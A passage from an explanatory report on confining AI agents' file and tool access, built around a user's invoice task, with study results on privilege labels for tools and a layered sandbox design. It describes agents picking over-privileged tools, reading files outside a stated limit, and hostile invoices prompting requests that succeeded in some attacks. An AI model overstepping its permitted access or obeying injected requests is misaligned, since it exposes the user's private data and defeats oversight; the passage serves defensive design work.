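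A written read limit could cause the same kind of conflict. If Ana's file said "read only the invoices folder" and "check every figure against its source", one agent might stay in the folder and another might open her bank statement. Dhuri tested forbidden web requests and an invented software package, but not read limits, and ran each combination only once. The study is therefore better evidence of how differently agents can interpret the same rule than of how often they would break a read limit.

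#### Labels on tools

An agent may also choose a powerful tool because it doesn't know which of its tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this on eight models with the 544 simulated tasks from ToolPrivBench. They added a privilege label to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". In other runs, they told the model to use the least powerful tool and retry after a failure, with or without the labels. They also tried labels that gave only a typical response time, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect.

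The largest improvement in safely completed tasks came from Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model:

| What the model received | Used a broad tool before trying every narrow one | Used a broad tool at any point | Completed the task without a broad tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| The instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
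| Labels and the instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of broad tools. Each narrow tool failed the first time the model called it and worked the second time. In a task to publish an article, the model without labels or the instruction tried one narrow tool and then switched to a broad one. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools once before switching. With labels and the instruction, it tried the first narrow tool again and succeeded.

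The combination wasn't best for every model. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 safely completed more tasks with the instruction alone, and Llama-3.1-8B completed fewer with any of the additions because it often called tools that didn't exist. The tools and their failures were simulated, and newer models may respond differently.

If Ana's agent had one tool for reading invoices and another for reading her whole home folder, a label could make the agent less likely to use the second after a connection error. But the label wouldn't stop the agent from calling that tool anyway. The labels also have to come from a source Ana trusts, because a dishonest supplier could mark a powerful tool as harmless.

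### A fixed limit around flexible decisions

Flexible decisions are safer inside a fixed outer limit. Let O be the files the outer limit allows, D the files that a classifier, a judging model or Ana allows during the task, and R the files the agent reads. If the system enforces both limits,

R ⊆ O ∩ D ⊆ O.

A mistake in D can give the agent a file in O that it doesn't need, or withhold one it needs, but it can't give the agent a file outside O. This holds even if an attacker controls every flexible decision, as long as the enforcement of O works.

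For Wednesday's task, Ana could start the agent in a sandbox that contains the invoices, last year's price lists and the bank folder, but nothing else from her home folder. The decisions inside it might then be:

| File | In the sandbox? | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice | Yes | A preset rule | The agent reads it without a question |
| An old price list | Yes | A judging model | The agent reads it if the model finds it necessary and safe |
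| The bank statement | Yes | Ana | The agent reads it if she agrees |
| A private key | No | Nobody | The agent can't read it |

If the judging model makes a mistake, the agent may read an old price list it doesn't need. If Ana also approves a request that came from a hostile invoice, the agent may read her bank statement, but it still can't read her private key. She should therefore include only files whose exposure she could accept in the worst case. On Monday, she doesn't need to include the bank folder.

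The systems described above can supply parts of this arrangement. Noyan's department list is a loose outer limit. YoloFS has the "deny" policy, and AgentBouncer accepts preset refusals that the judging model can't overrule. Joos and Pradel's test used no such refusals, because they didn't want to tailor the system to known attacks. Preset refusals could have stopped some of the 36 successful attacks. A sandbox that starts empty is still a more reliable outer limit than a list of refusals.

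Landlock works well as an outer limit because a running program can add restrictions but never remove them, so nothing the agent reads or runs can widen that limit. Zhong and colleagues criticise this property because it makes the policy hard to adapt to the task, but YoloFS or a judging model can handle the decisions that need to change.

A fixed rule can also depend on what the agent has already read. Under Noyan's proposal for rules that apply during a run, Ana could give the agent both the bank statement and the central bank's website, but block the website once the agent has opened the statement. The agent would have to look up the exchange rate first. The harness could enforce this with a simple record of what the agent has read, and no model would have to judge whether a web request was suspicious. The rule would sometimes block harmless work, such as looking up a second rate later.

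The outer limit will sometimes be too narrow, so the agent needs a way to report this. AgentBouncer adds a note to the tool's output when its judging model rejects a request, and Iyer and Babu's system prompts the user for help when none of its trusted tools can provide the missing authorisation. In Ana's case, the harness should show her the path that the agent couldn't open and leave the sandbox unchanged. She can then decide whether to restart the task with that file included.
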